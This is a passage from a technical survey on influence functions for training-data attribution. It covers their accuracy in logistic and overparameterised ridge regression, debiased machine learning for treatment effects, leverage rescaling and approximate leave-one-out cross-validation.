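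Suppose the curvature is at least c everywhere within a distance r of the end of the Newton step. Moving outwards from that point, the slope rises by at least c for each unit of distance. Beyond a distance of C/c, this rise exceeds the leftover gradient, so the loss is increasing. If C/c is less than r, the loss has a minimum within C/c of the end of the step. Because the logistic loss is convex, this minimum is the refitted model. The argument still holds if the curvature falls below c farther away.

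Rubinstein and Hopkins derived concrete error rates for unpenalised logistic regression with independent, standard normal features. The labels need not follow the logistic model, but the length of θ* must stay roughly constant as d grows. The theorem covers k deletions when both k and d are much smaller than √n. Its upper and lower bounds on the errors match up to logarithmic factors.

For one deletion, the Newton-step estimate has an error of order d/n², and it differs from the influence formula's estimate by order d^(3/2)/n². When d is large, this difference dominates the influence formula's error. The following table applies these rates to a million examples with 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. All quantities are distances between weight vectors.

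| Quantity | Order | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the fitted to the population weights | √(d/n) | 10⁻² |
| Removal effect of one example | √d/n | 10⁻⁵ |
| Error of the influence formula | d^(3/2)/n² | 10⁻⁹ |
| Error of the Newton-step estimate | d/n² | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The formula's relative error is about d/n, or one part in 10,000. In an unpenalised logistic regression, d/n is also the average leverage, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* rescales the estimate to correct for this shortfall. The formula predicts the removal effect to about four digits, even though the effect is a thousand times smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the weights.

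By the same rough estimate, the bound of Fisher and colleagues allows the sample and population influence functions to differ by √(d/n), or about 1 per cent. The attribution scores could then be a hundred times more accurate about removal effects in this dataset than about the population influence function. It would therefore be unjustified to trust the scores as precisely about what such an example does in general as about what it did to this model.

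For a single deletion, the worst error among the million examples is of the same order as the average error. This resolves Víšek's worry about searching a whole dataset for its most influential examples, at least when the features are Gaussian.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for some targets because, as Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge, it bounds the length of the error in the weights but not its direction. If deleting an example moves the weights almost at right angles to the gradient of the target, the removal effect on that target is close to zero. An error that is negligible relative to the movement of the weights may then be large relative to the effect, and could reverse the sign of a very small score.

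For k randomly chosen deletions, the formula's error is about (k + d)/n of the removal effect. Part of this error is predictable. Deleting k examples leaves, on average, (n − k)/n of the curvature, so the formula underestimates the effect of every random deletion of that size by about the same factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose multiplying the estimate by n/(n − k) in addition to correcting for leverage. This factor is the same for all subsets of one size, so it doesn't change the LDS.

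The example in the table, with 100 features, is within the theorem's range, though not by a huge margin. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the average rates for random deletions hold until k or d reaches some constant fraction of n. Their simulation goes beyond the proven range, with 512 features and 65,536 examples (√n = 256), and the Newton-step estimate was still substantially more accurate than the influence formula.

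### Checking by retraining

Koh and Liang made an early machine-learning comparison of the formula with actual retraining. They trained a logistic regression to recognise the ten handwritten digits, using 55,000 images and 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits. They chose a test image that the model had misclassified, picked the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores, and retrained without each one in turn. They reported that the predicted and actual changes in the test loss "matched closely", but did not give a correlation coefficient for this model in their text.

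The formula was also accurate when Koh and Liang replaced the exact computation of H⁻¹ with an estimate built from randomly chosen training images, averaged over ten runs of 5,000 steps each. The estimate took less computation, using fewer image evaluations than there were images in the dataset. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

The later theory does not fully explain this success. The model has 7,840 weights, which is one for every seven of its 55,000 images and far more than √55,000, about 235. Without a penalty, its loss has no unique minimum, because adding the same numbers to the weights of all ten digits leaves every prediction unchanged. Koh and Liang used a penalty of 0.01, which makes the minimum unique and adds curvature that remains whichever images are deleted. *Rescaled Influence Functions* found on another image dataset that the plain formula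 became accurate only under strong regularisation, so the penalty probably helped here too.

In another experiment, closer to the case of few parameters, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients from 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving one alongside the three who had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. For a misclassified child, however, the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest.

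The formula convincingly finds the responsible examples here, but the sizes of those four scores are less reliable. Only four patients carry any information about the weight for being a child. In an unpenalised linear regression, their leverages would average at least a quarter, although d/n for the whole dataset is only 0.6 per cent. The formula therefore probably understates the effect of deleting one of them. Real datasets with rare categories don't spread information evenly over the examples as Gaussian features do. The single yes among 1,000 labels is the extreme case, where the prediction is useless even though the model has only one parameter and plenty of data.

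Koh and colleagues later tested the deletion of whole groups, using logistic regression on five datasets that included the hospital data. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the examples. For many groups, they chose examples that had something in common, such as a shared feature or similar gradients, so that deleting the group would change the model substantially. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the formula usually underestimated the size of the effect, often by a large margin. They also constructed cases in which predicted and actual effects do not correlate so closely, so the high correlations depend on properties of real data that their theory does not identify.

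## Causal effects estimated with neural networks

The guarantees for logistic regression required a curved loss and far fewer weights than examples. Semiparametric theory can give valid results for neural networks with neither property, as long as the network is only a tool for estimating something else. The best-developed case is estimating the average effect of a treatment.

### The average treatment effect

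Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, analysed about 300,000 customers of a US retailer that mails out catalogues. Let A be 1 for a customer who received a catalogue and 0 for one who did not, let Y be the customer's spending, and let X be what the retailer knew about the customer beforehand. Write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the mean spending of customers of type x with and without a catalogue, and π(x) for the probability that such a customer receives one. The average treatment effect is

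ψ = E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)].

This number is a causal effect only under two assumptions. Among customers with the same X, receiving a catalogue must be unrelated to what they would have spent with or without one. π(X) must also stay away from 0 and 1, so that customers of every type appear in both groups.

If the model allows every distribution, the efficient influence function, as Nabi gives it, is

φ(X, A, Y) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) − ψ + A(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X)).

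The first three terms give the expected effect for this type of customer minus the average effect. The other two divide the difference between a customer's actual and expected spending by the probability of the treatment the customer received. A customer who had a 10 per cent chance of getting a catalogue and got one represents ten similar customers, so the difference is multiplied by ten.

Nabi points out that knowing π exactly would not improve the best achievable precision, because the target doesn't depend on how the retailer chooses whom to mail. Knowing μ₁ and μ₀ would improve it, since the last two terms would disappear.

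These three functions are unknown, so neural networks are used to estimate them. One network predicts spending from X among customers who received a catalogue, another does the same for those who did not, and a third predicts who receives one. The estimate of ψ is the average of the expression above over all customers, with the term −ψ removed and the networks' predictions in place of μ₁, μ₀ and π. This is the main example of debiased machine learning, which uses an influence function to correct the errors that flexible prediction methods would otherwise introduce into the estimate.

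### A product of two errors

The simplest alternative is to average the difference between the two spending predictions. If the network for μ₁ overestimates everyone's spending by $2, that average is also $2 too high. The correction removes most of this error. Taking the expected value of the corrected estimate of E[μ₁(X)], with the networks held fixed, leaves an error of

E[(π(X) − π̂(X))(μ₁(X) − μ̂₁(X))/π̂(X)],

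where the hats denote the networks' predictions. Suppose the true probability of a catalogue is 0.5 for everyone and the third network puts it at 0.55. The remaining error is then 0.05 × 2/0.55, or about 18 cents. If either network were exactly right, it would be zero.

For the estimate to be asymptotically linear, this product has to be small compared with n^(−1/2). This holds if each network's typical error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 customers, and errors measured on a standardised scale, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The uncorrected average would need the error in predicted spending to be well below 0.01, which is much harder to achieve. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show for a related model that the bias of an uncorrected estimate generally shrinks more slowly than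 n^(−1/2). The bias comes from regularisation, which stabilises flexible methods by introducing some systematic error.

### Cross-fitting

The calculation above held the networks fixed, which is valid only if they were not trained on the customers in the average. Cross-fitting meets this condition by splitting the data in two, training the networks on one half and computing the corrected average on the other. The analyst then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Every customer is used in both training and averaging, but no customer's predictions come from a network trained on that customer's data.

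Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an example to show what can happen without cross-fitting. Their artificial prediction method returns the true regression function plus a tiny share of the gap between each person's outcome and that function. Its error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2), far faster than the theory requires. Yet when the same people are used for both training and averaging, the final estimate has a bias that grows relative to n^(−1/2), which cross-fitting removes.

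The problem is especially clear when an overparameterised network fits its training data exactly. Y − μ̂₁(X) is then zero for every treated customer in those data, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the uncorrected average. On the other half of the data, which the network was not trained on, Y − μ̂₁(X) reflects its actual prediction errors and the correction works.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) compares methods with and without the correction and cross-fitting in a simulation with 10,000 repetitions. With both, nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.5 per cent of the time. With the correction alone, they did so 91.1 per cent of the time. Methods without the correction reached only 81.5 to 85.3 per cent, whether or not they used cross-fitting.

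### Which networks qualify

The corrected estimate depends on a network only through its predictions. Two networks with different weights and identical outputs give the same estimate, so the weights need not be unique. The loss need not be convex in the weights, and the estimate uses no Hessian. Training may stop early or depend on chance, as long as the predictions are accurate enough. Chernozhukov and colleagues also allow random forests, which have no weights to differentiate. Of the seven conditions for the attribution formula, only the differentiable target is still needed, because φ is the derivative of ψ and is the same function whether or not a network is trained.

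The accuracy requirement replaces the other six, but someone has to prove that a given kind of network meets it. Farrell and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks whose depth grows like log n. One of their conditions concerns the curvature of the expected loss as a function of the predictions. Moving the predictions away from the best ones must raise the expected loss at least in proportion to the squared distance. Squared error and the logistic loss both satisfy this condition, even when many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

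They did not use cross-fitting. They argued that deep networks need a lot of data, so the harm from training on half the sample could outweigh the benefit. They also proved directly that the overfitting term is negligible for their networks.

This proof doesn't cover overparameterised networks. For n observations and d continuous characteristics, the number of weights in the networks grows like n^(d/(β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where β is the number of derivatives that the unknown functions have. The theorem on treatment effects requires β to exceed d, which keeps the number of weights below about √n. This requirement is also a severe smoothness assumption. The catalogue data have 150 characteristics, and if all of them were continuous, the spending and mailing functions would need more than 150 derivatives. The proof also assumes that training finds a global minimum of the loss.

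*Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (Yan, Chen and Yao, 2025) covers networks much wider than the number of observations, and analyses the result of training instead of an ideal minimum. The networks start from random weights and are trained with a penalty on the squared weights. Training then stays close to a kernel method, which is linear in its parameters. The paper proves that the estimate of a low-dimensional effect is asymptotically normal with an error of order n^(−1/2).

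Their method estimates the effect and the network together by minimising a single loss, with no separate model of who gets treated, and the weights matter again here. Take the model Y = bA + f(X) + noise, in which b is the effect and f is the network. For b̂ to be well behaved, the loss must be nearly flat when f changes in the direction of π(X). At a minimum of the loss, it is flat in every direction that small changes to the weights can produce, but π(X) might not be one of them. Yan and colleagues give the extreme example of a network whose weights are all equal within each layer. The number of directions in which f can change then grows only with the network's depth, not its width. They show that such cases are improbable when a very wide network is randomly initialised. Debiased machine learning avoids the problem because its correction uses a separate estimate of π(X).

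### Experiments with influence-function corrections

Vowels, Akbari and colleagues (2022) tested these corrections in *A Free Lunch with Influence Functions?* on data with known true effects. Two of their datasets simulate one-year mortality among cancer patients on one or two therapies, and the outcome is more strongly curved in the second dataset. Some patients had less than a 1 per cent chance of receiving one of the treatments, which comes close to violating the assumption that both groups include every type of patient. The third dataset, IHDP, is a standard benchmark with 747 cases and 25 characteristics. Many of the candidate networks had far more weights than IHDP has cases, since the search allowed up to 14 layers of up to 200 units.

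The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect over 100 simulated datasets for CFR, a standard causal network, and for plain linear or logistic regression. "Own π̂" means the correction used treatment probabilities from the same type of model, and "ensemble π̂" means it used probabilities from a weighted combination of several methods.

| Data | Outcome model | No correction | Corrected, own π̂ | Corrected, ensemble π̂ |
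| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, simpler (n = 5,000) | CFR network | 0.0114 | 0.0042 | 0.0006 |
| | Regression | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Cancer, curved (n = 5,000) | CFR network | 0.0185 | 0.0060 | 0.0007 |
| | Regression | 0.0024 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| IHDP (n = 747) | CFR network | 0.7709 | 0.2865 | 0.2626 |
| | Regression | 0.1818 | 0.0576 | 0.1322 |

On the cancer data, the correction with good treatment probabilities reduced the network's error by a factor of about 20 or more without any retraining, as the product formula predicts when μ̂ is poor and π̂ is good. The correction slightly worsened a regression that was already accurate. On IHDP, a different way of applying the influence function raised the error of one of Vowels and colleagues' own networks from 0.03 to 8.7. They explain that the correction is a linear step, so it can overshoot when the starting estimate is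 bad, and they know of no way to tell from the data whether the starting estimate is good enough.

The confidence intervals assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed. In the initial comparison, none of the methods produced normally distributed estimates on IHDP. But Vowels and colleagues fitted their final models to the full data without cross-fitting, so the experiments did not test the complete procedure the theory recommends.

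### One customer's effect on the estimate

Even for the average treatment effect, the influence function doesn't reliably predict how deleting one customer would change the estimate. Suppose the retailer has 20,000 customers split into two halves, mails catalogues to a random 50 per cent of all customers, and measures spending in units where the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1. Deleting a customer who received a catalogue removes a term of about 2/20,000, or 0.0001, from the estimate, which is the effect that φ describes.

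Deleting the customer also means retraining the network for μ₁ on that customer's half of the data. If retraining typically shifts its predictions for the other half by about 0.05, the estimate adds the shifts for customers without a catalogue and subtracts them for those with one, so they mostly cancel. About 0.05/√10,000 remains in that half's average, which changes the overall estimate by 0.00025. This is more than twice the effect that φ describes, though both are tiny compared with the standard error of about 0.014. The attribution is therefore wrong even though the confidence interval is unaffected, as with the median.

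### The prediction at a single input

Attribution is usually about a different target anyway, such as a model's output on one test input x. The corresponding population quantity is the mean outcome at that input, ψ = E[Y | X = x]. Suppose first that X is discrete and takes the value x with probability p. Mixing a small share t of a point mass at (x, y) into the population changes the mean at x to

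((1 − t)pψ + ty) / ((1 − t)p + t),

whose derivative at t = 0 is (y − ψ)/p. A point mass at any other input changes nothing. The influence function is therefore

φ(X, Y) = 1{X = x}(Y − ψ)/p,

where 1{X = x} equals 1 if X = x and 0 otherwise. If the outcomes at x have variance σ², then φ has variance σ²/p. Dividing by n gives σ²/(np), the variance of an average of np observations, which is about how many the sample contains at x.

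This variance quickly becomes very large. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, have about a million combinations. A sample of a million examples contains about one of each on average, so the efficiency bound for the mean at x is no smaller than the noise variance of a single observation.

With a continuous input, p is zero and no influence function exists in the nonparametric model. Suppose a path changes the distribution of Y only for inputs within a distance ε of x, with score S = Y − E[Y | X] there and zero elsewhere. Along this path the mean at x changes at rate σ², however small ε is, so an influence function φ would have to satisfy E[φS] = σ². But E[φS] can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of φ and S, and the standard deviation of S goes to zero as ε shrinks, so no φ with finite variance can satisfy this equation for every ε.

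Curth and colleagues reach the same conclusion by averaging the target over a small cell around x. This average has an influence function for every positive cell width, but its limit as the width shrinks to zero does not. One of their practical solutions is to estimate averages over groups of similar inputs, which have ordinary confidence intervals. For attribution, this would mean studying a model's average behaviour on a group of similar images instead of its behaviour on one image.

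A network can still predict well at x even though the influence function doesn't exist. If the true function is smooth, nearby examples are informative, and predictions can converge to it at a rate slower than n^(−1/2). But there is no efficiency bound and no expansion in terms of individual observations.

A model with a fixed number of weights avoids the problem, as logistic regression did, because its few weights make the prediction at x depend on data everywhere else. This works less well as the model grows. In linear regression with d independent standard normal features and noise variance σ², the influence function of the prediction at x has variance σ²‖x‖², which is about σ²d for a typical x. The prediction's approximate variance is therefore σ²d/n, which reaches the noise variance when d = n, and an overparameterised model has d > n.

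Averaging the loss over the whole population restores the influence function, but the result is not very informative about training. If the target is the lowest expected loss that any prediction function can achieve, its influence function at an example is the best function's loss on that example minus that function's average loss. The example's effect on the best function does not contribute, because small changes to that function do not change the expected loss to first order. The scores would rank training examples by how hard they are to predict.

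### Targets with kinks

Some targets are not differentiable even though they depend on only two well-behaved numbers. In *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, Hirano and Porter (2009) consider the mean outcome under the better of two treatments, max(θ₀, θ₁), where θ₀ and θ₁ are the mean outcomes under each. This target has a kink where θ₀ = θ₁. They prove that at such a point it has no regular estimator, and no estimator that is free of bias at the scale of n^(−1/2) under all small shifts of the distribution.

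The argument starts with normally distributed estimates of θ₀ and θ₁. The expected value of any statistic computed from them is a smooth function of the true means, so it can't equal a function with a kink at every value of those means. In large samples many estimation problems behave like this normal one, so the result carries over to them. Suppose the two treatments are equally good and their means are estimated independently, each with standard error s. The larger estimate is then too high by 0.56s on average. More data makes s smaller, but the bias is still 0.56s. Corrections can reduce the bias, but Hirano and Porter cite a theorem showing that the variance grows without limit as the bias is pushed towards zero.

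Attribution targets can have such kinks. For example, a classifier's confidence, its largest predicted probability, has a kink wherever two labels tie for the largest. The theorem matters only for inputs close to a tie, but those are often the inputs people want explained.

The prediction at a continuous input has no kink, but it is still not differentiable, because arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can change it without limit. Hirano and Porter cite a 1991 result by Aad van der Vaart, which also covers infinite-dimensional models. It shows that, under a mild further condition, a target with a regular estimator must be differentiable, so such a prediction has no regular estimator at the n^(−1/2) rate either.

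### Attribution for one fitted model

Training-data attribution concerns how example i affected a particular trained model, not a population. With deterministic training, the effect of removing the example exists whether or not E[Y | X = x] has an influence function.

But under this reply, semiparametric theory contributes almost nothing. Without a population target there is no efficiency bound, no normal approximation, and no reason to expect that an example's score would be similar in another sample. Only the derivative of the fitted weights remains, and it requires a unique minimum and invertible curvature, neither of which debiased machine learning requires. The success of neural networks in estimating treatment effects is therefore not evidence that their attribution scores are accurate.

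One population target does stay close to the practitioner's question. Let T(P) be the average prediction at x over all training sets of n examples drawn from P, and over all the random choices made in training. If predictions are bounded, T changes smoothly with P even when the weights are not unique, since changing P only changes how likely each training set is. Its influence function is

φ(z) = n(E[f̂(x) | Z₁ = z] − T(P)),

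where f̂(x) is the trained network's prediction and Z₁ is the first training example. Divided by n, it is the average effect on the prediction of including z in place of a random example.

This is a semiparametric influence function and also a sensible measure of attribution. However, it averages over hypothetical training sets, so it can differ greatly from the effect of z on the one model in use, and estimating it directly takes many training runs. Semiparametric theory also gives no general reason to expect ∇mᵀH⁻¹g_i to approximate it in a large network.

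## Linear regression with more parameters than examples

Large neural networks have more weights than training examples, a non-convex loss and random training, so when an attribution score fails, it is hard to tell which of these is the cause. A linear regression can also have more weights than examples, but its loss is convex and a formula gives its solution. It therefore shows the effect of overparameterisation alone.

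### The exact effect of one deletion

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the inputs x_i, each with d features, and let y be the vector of labels. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

½ Σ (y_i − x_iᵀθ)² + ½ λ‖θ‖².

The penalty λ gives this loss curvature in every direction, so the minimum is unique even when d exceeds n. The Hessian of the summed loss is A = XᵀX + λI, and the fitted weights are θ̂ = A⁻¹Xᵀy. (Using the sum instead of the mean absorbs the factor 1/n in the attribution score.)

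Write r_i = y_i − x_iᵀθ̂ for the residual of example i and h_i = x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i for its leverage. The full gradient is zero at θ̂, so deleting example i leaves a gradient of x_i r_i. It also removes x_i x_iᵀ from the Hessian. The remaining loss is still quadratic, which means that a single Newton step reaches its minimum exactly:

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ = −(A − x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹ x_i r_i.

The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard rule for updating an inverse matrix, turns (A − x_i x_iᵀ)⁻¹x_i into A⁻¹x_i/(1 − h_i). The exact change in the weights is therefore

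θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ = −A⁻¹x_i r_i / (1 − h_i).

The influence formula gives −A⁻¹x_i r_i. It has the right direction but omits the factor 1/(1 − h_i), as it does in ordinary linear regression.

With no penalty and d < n, the average leverage is d/n. If all examples have about the same leverage, the removal effect is 1.1 times the score when d/n is 0.1, twice the score when it is 0.5, and ten times the score when it is 0.9.

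### Fitting the data exactly

Now let d exceed n, and suppose no training input is a linear combination of the others. Then some weight vectors fit every label exactly. As λ goes to zero, the ridge weights approach the shortest of these vectors, called the minimum-norm solution.

The n × n matrix K = XXᵀ, which contains the inner products between training inputs, makes it easier to see what happens in this limit:

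r_i = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹y]_i and 1 − h_i = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii.

Both quantities shrink in proportion to λ. The influence formula contains only the residual, so every attribution score goes to zero. The removal effect contains the ratio of the two, in which λ cancels:

r_i / (1 − h_i) → [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives this limit as a shortcut for cross-validation, because the ratio is the error on example i of a model trained without that example.

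For two examples with three features, x₁ = (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and x₂ = (1, 1, 0) with label 2, the minimum-norm weights are (1, 1, 0). Removing the second example changes the weights to (1, 0, 0), so the prediction at the test input (0, 1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. The formula predicts no change because the second example's residual is zero. The table shows the formula's predicted change approaching zero as the penalty shrinks.

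| Penalty λ | Residual r₂ | 1 − h₂ | Attribution score | Removal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.240 | −0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.084 | −0.077 | −0.916 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | −0.0097 | −0.990 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The influence estimates are zero because every gradient g_i is zero at the minimum-norm solution. Damping the Hessian doesn't help, because multiplying zero by any inverse matrix gives zero. The flat directions of the loss are not the cause. The unpenalised loss is flat along the third feature, but neither training input has a component in that direction, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

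Deleting the first example changes nothing, because (1, 1, 0) is also the shortest weight vector that fits the second example alone. The formula gives both examples a score of zero, even though deleting the second would change the weights.

The difference arises because deleting example i removes the component of θ̂ along the part of x_i orthogonal to the span of the other inputs. For x₂ this part is (0, 1, 0), and in general its squared length is 1/[K⁻¹]_ii.

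These lengths also determine whether the scores still rank examples correctly when λ is tiny but positive. For a given prediction, each example's score is then approximately the effect of removing that example, multiplied by λ and divided by the corresponding squared length. If the lengths are similar, the scores are far too small but in the right order, and the LDS measures only the order. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 independent standard normal features, the squared lengths typically vary by only about 4.5 per cent.

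Near-duplicates are different, because only a short component of each lies outside the span of the other inputs. Suppose the training inputs are A = (1, 0, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 0), both with label 1, and C = (0, 1, 0.1, 0), a near-duplicate of B, with label 1.05. Deleting A moves the minimum-norm weights by a distance of 1, and deleting B moves them by 0.4. But for a very small λ, the formula predicts that deleting B will move the weights about 40 times as far as deleting A.

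When the model fits the training data exactly, the sample influence function also stops approximating the population one. If the population weights θ* are unique, their influence function is Σ⁻¹x(y − xᵀθ*), where Σ = E[xxᵀ], and it is non-zero for any example with a noisy label. The sample version is zero for every training example, whereas in logistic regression with few features it approached the population version. Jaeckel's variance estimate, which sums the squared scores, would also be zero, as if the weights were known without error.

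Exact fitting is not necessarily bad practice either. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* analyses a model whose many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. When the features greatly outnumber the examples, the prediction error is lowest as the ridge penalty λ approaches zero, even with noisy labels.

### Deleting groups

The exact formula for ridge regression extends to a set T of deleted examples:

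θ̂₋T − θ̂ = −A⁻¹X_Tᵀ (I − L_T)⁻¹ r_T.

X_T and r_T hold the inputs and residuals of the deleted examples. L_T is a square matrix with entries x_iᵀA⁻¹x_j. Its diagonal holds the leverages, and its other entries describe how the deleted examples overlap. The influence formula replaces (I − L_T)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves out both the leverages and the overlap.

When training examples overlap, the exact effects of removing each one alone may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the case with two training inputs, the minimum-norm prediction at (1, 0, 0) is 1. It stays at 1 if either example is deleted but falls to 0 if both are. The two individual effects therefore sum to 0, while deleting both examples changes the prediction by −1.

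Koh and colleagues included one overparameterised dataset, DogFish, in their tests of group deletion with logistic regression. It has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.89 there too. But cross-validation had selected a stronger penalty for DogFish than for any of their other datasets, and correlations generally rose with the penalty. This result therefore provides little evidence about models that fit their data exactly.

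Koh and colleagues also analysed groups made up of k identical copies of one example. If each copy has leverage h, the Newton-step estimate for a prediction is the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh. If ten copies each have leverage 0.09, their combined effect is ten times the influence estimate, though the influence estimate for any one copy is only 9 per cent too low. When the penalty is small compared with the largest curvature of the loss, this factor can vary widely between groups. They used this to build artificial data in which the influence and Newton-step estimates were only weakly correlated.

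In other artificial data, the two estimates had opposite signs for some groups. To see how this can happen, suppose two deleted examples don't overlap, and their scores for some prediction are +3 and −4. The formula gives a total of −1. But if their leverages are 0.5 and 0, the actual effects are +6 and −4, for a total of +2.

Predictions were better for groups that arise naturally. In one task, a model decided whether a text described a chemical as the cause of a disease, and simple rules had supplied the training labels. The predicted effects of deleting all the examples labelled by each rule had a rank correlation of 1 with the actual effects on overall test loss. In a second task, crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The correlation for deleting one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre.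 Both datasets had far more examples than features, so the average leverage was low.

### Rescaled influence functions

The leverage correction is cheap to add. *Rescaled Influence Functions* proposes dividing each score by 1 − h_i and then adding the results for the deleted examples. In terms of the exact formula for groups, this keeps the diagonal of L_T and ignores the overlaps. For logistic regression the leverage is

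h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i,

where p_i is the predicted probability of a yes and H is here the Hessian of the summed loss. The same inverse Hessian serves every example, so the method costs little more than the original formula.

The experiments used six datasets. For the images, sounds and film reviews, a pretrained network with fixed weights converted each example into a list of features. For the emails, the features were the words they contained. A logistic regression with a mild penalty then learned to separate two classes.

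| Dataset | Classes | Features d | Examples n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESC-50 | Natural and artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 |
| Cat vs Dog | Images | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| Truck vs Automobile | Images | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| DogFish | Images | 2,048 | 1,800 |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate emails | 3,294 | 4,137 |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 |

For the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins deleted between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples and refitted the model each time. Some of the deleted sets were random, some contained similar examples, and some contained examples with especially high or low scores. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss, and nearly matched the Newton-step estimates for the whole set. The original formula usually underestimated the changes.

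On Cat vs Dog, the original formula also put the deleted sets in the wrong order, because the relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how the sets had been chosen. The rescaled estimates remained accurate. If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number and leaves their order unchanged, which helps to explain why Koh and colleagues found such high correlations elsewhere.

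Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the number of IMDB examples, n. The original and rescaled formulas agreed when n was much larger than d, but the original lost accuracy much faster as n fell. The rescaled estimates were noticeably imperfect on some of the reduced IMDB samples and on ESC-50.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested single examples that should have high leverage. They added a test image of a truck or a car to the training set with the wrong label, then predicted how deleting it would change the model's output for that image. The original formula tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled one was much closer. Someone using the original scores to search for deliberately corrupted data could therefore overlook an influential image.

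The theorem behind the method bounds the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton-step estimate for the whole set. It assumes that:

- every example's loss is convex;
- no example has a leverage close to 1 or an unusually large gradient;
- different examples overlap little;
- the target does not depend too heavily on the direction of any one example.

Identical copies violate the assumption about overlap. Ten copies with leverage 0.09 each need a correction factor of 10, but rescaling gives only 1.1. Exact fitting violates the assumption about leverage, so the theorem applies when d > n only if a penalty keeps every leverage away from 1.

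Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to linear regression with Gaussian features and d somewhat below n. For the most influential set of k examples, the error relative to the effect is then roughly k√d/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the dimensions of Cat vs Dog, this is about 5 per cent for 10 deletions and more than 200 per cent for 480, which is 5 per cent of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results for the larger sets. It still improves greatly on the earlier bound by Giordano and colleagues, which by the same calculation requires k to be below about n/d². For Cat vs Dog that is 0.002, so the earlier bound wouldn't cover even one deletion.

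For models with far fewer features, Rubinstein and Hopkins later proved that rescaled estimates are almost as accurate as the Newton step, even for the worst choice of examples to delete.

### Approximate leave-one-out

Statisticians also use the leverage correction to estimate how well a model will predict new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one example, and averages the errors on the omitted examples. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, replace each refit with one Newton step. If ℓ′_i and ℓ″_i are the first and second derivatives of example i's loss with respect to its prediction, the prediction for example i without example i is approximately

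x_iᵀθ̂ + (ℓ′_i/ℓ″_i) · h_i/(1 − h_i).

For squared error, this gives a leave-one-out error of r_i/(1 − h_i), which is exact for ridge regression. Without the leverage correction, the estimated error would be r_i(1 + h_i), which goes to zero as the model approaches an exact fit, so the model would appear to predict new data perfectly.

The theory lets n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, and d may be larger than n. It assumes Gaussian features, a loss whose second derivative changes smoothly, and curvature that stays above some positive constant between the original and refitted weights. The largest approximation error among all n examples is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Deleting an example typically changes the prediction at its own input by an amount that does not shrink with n, so the relative error goes to zero.

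But attribution usually concerns a different test input. When d is proportional to n, deleting one example changes the prediction at an unrelated input by only about 1/√n, which is the same order as the error bound. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accurate attribution at unrelated inputs, even though the estimate uses the same Newton step.

The bound also weakens as the model approaches an exact fit. With d > n, only the penalty provides curvature in some directions, and the bound grows at least as fast as 1/λ³ as λ shrinks. In Rahnama Rad and Maleki's simulations, the approximation deteriorated for extremely small penalties, especially when d exceeded n. They do not consider this serious, because the penalties that minimised the estimated prediction error tended to be much larger. That is reasonable when the goal is to choose a penalty, but less reassuring for someone explaining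 a model that already fits its data exactly.

With an adequate penalty, the method works well in practice. On recordings from neurons in a rat's brain, with 3,133 observations and 10,000 features, the approximation was very close to full leave-one-out cross-validation and took 7 seconds instead of almost 17 hours.

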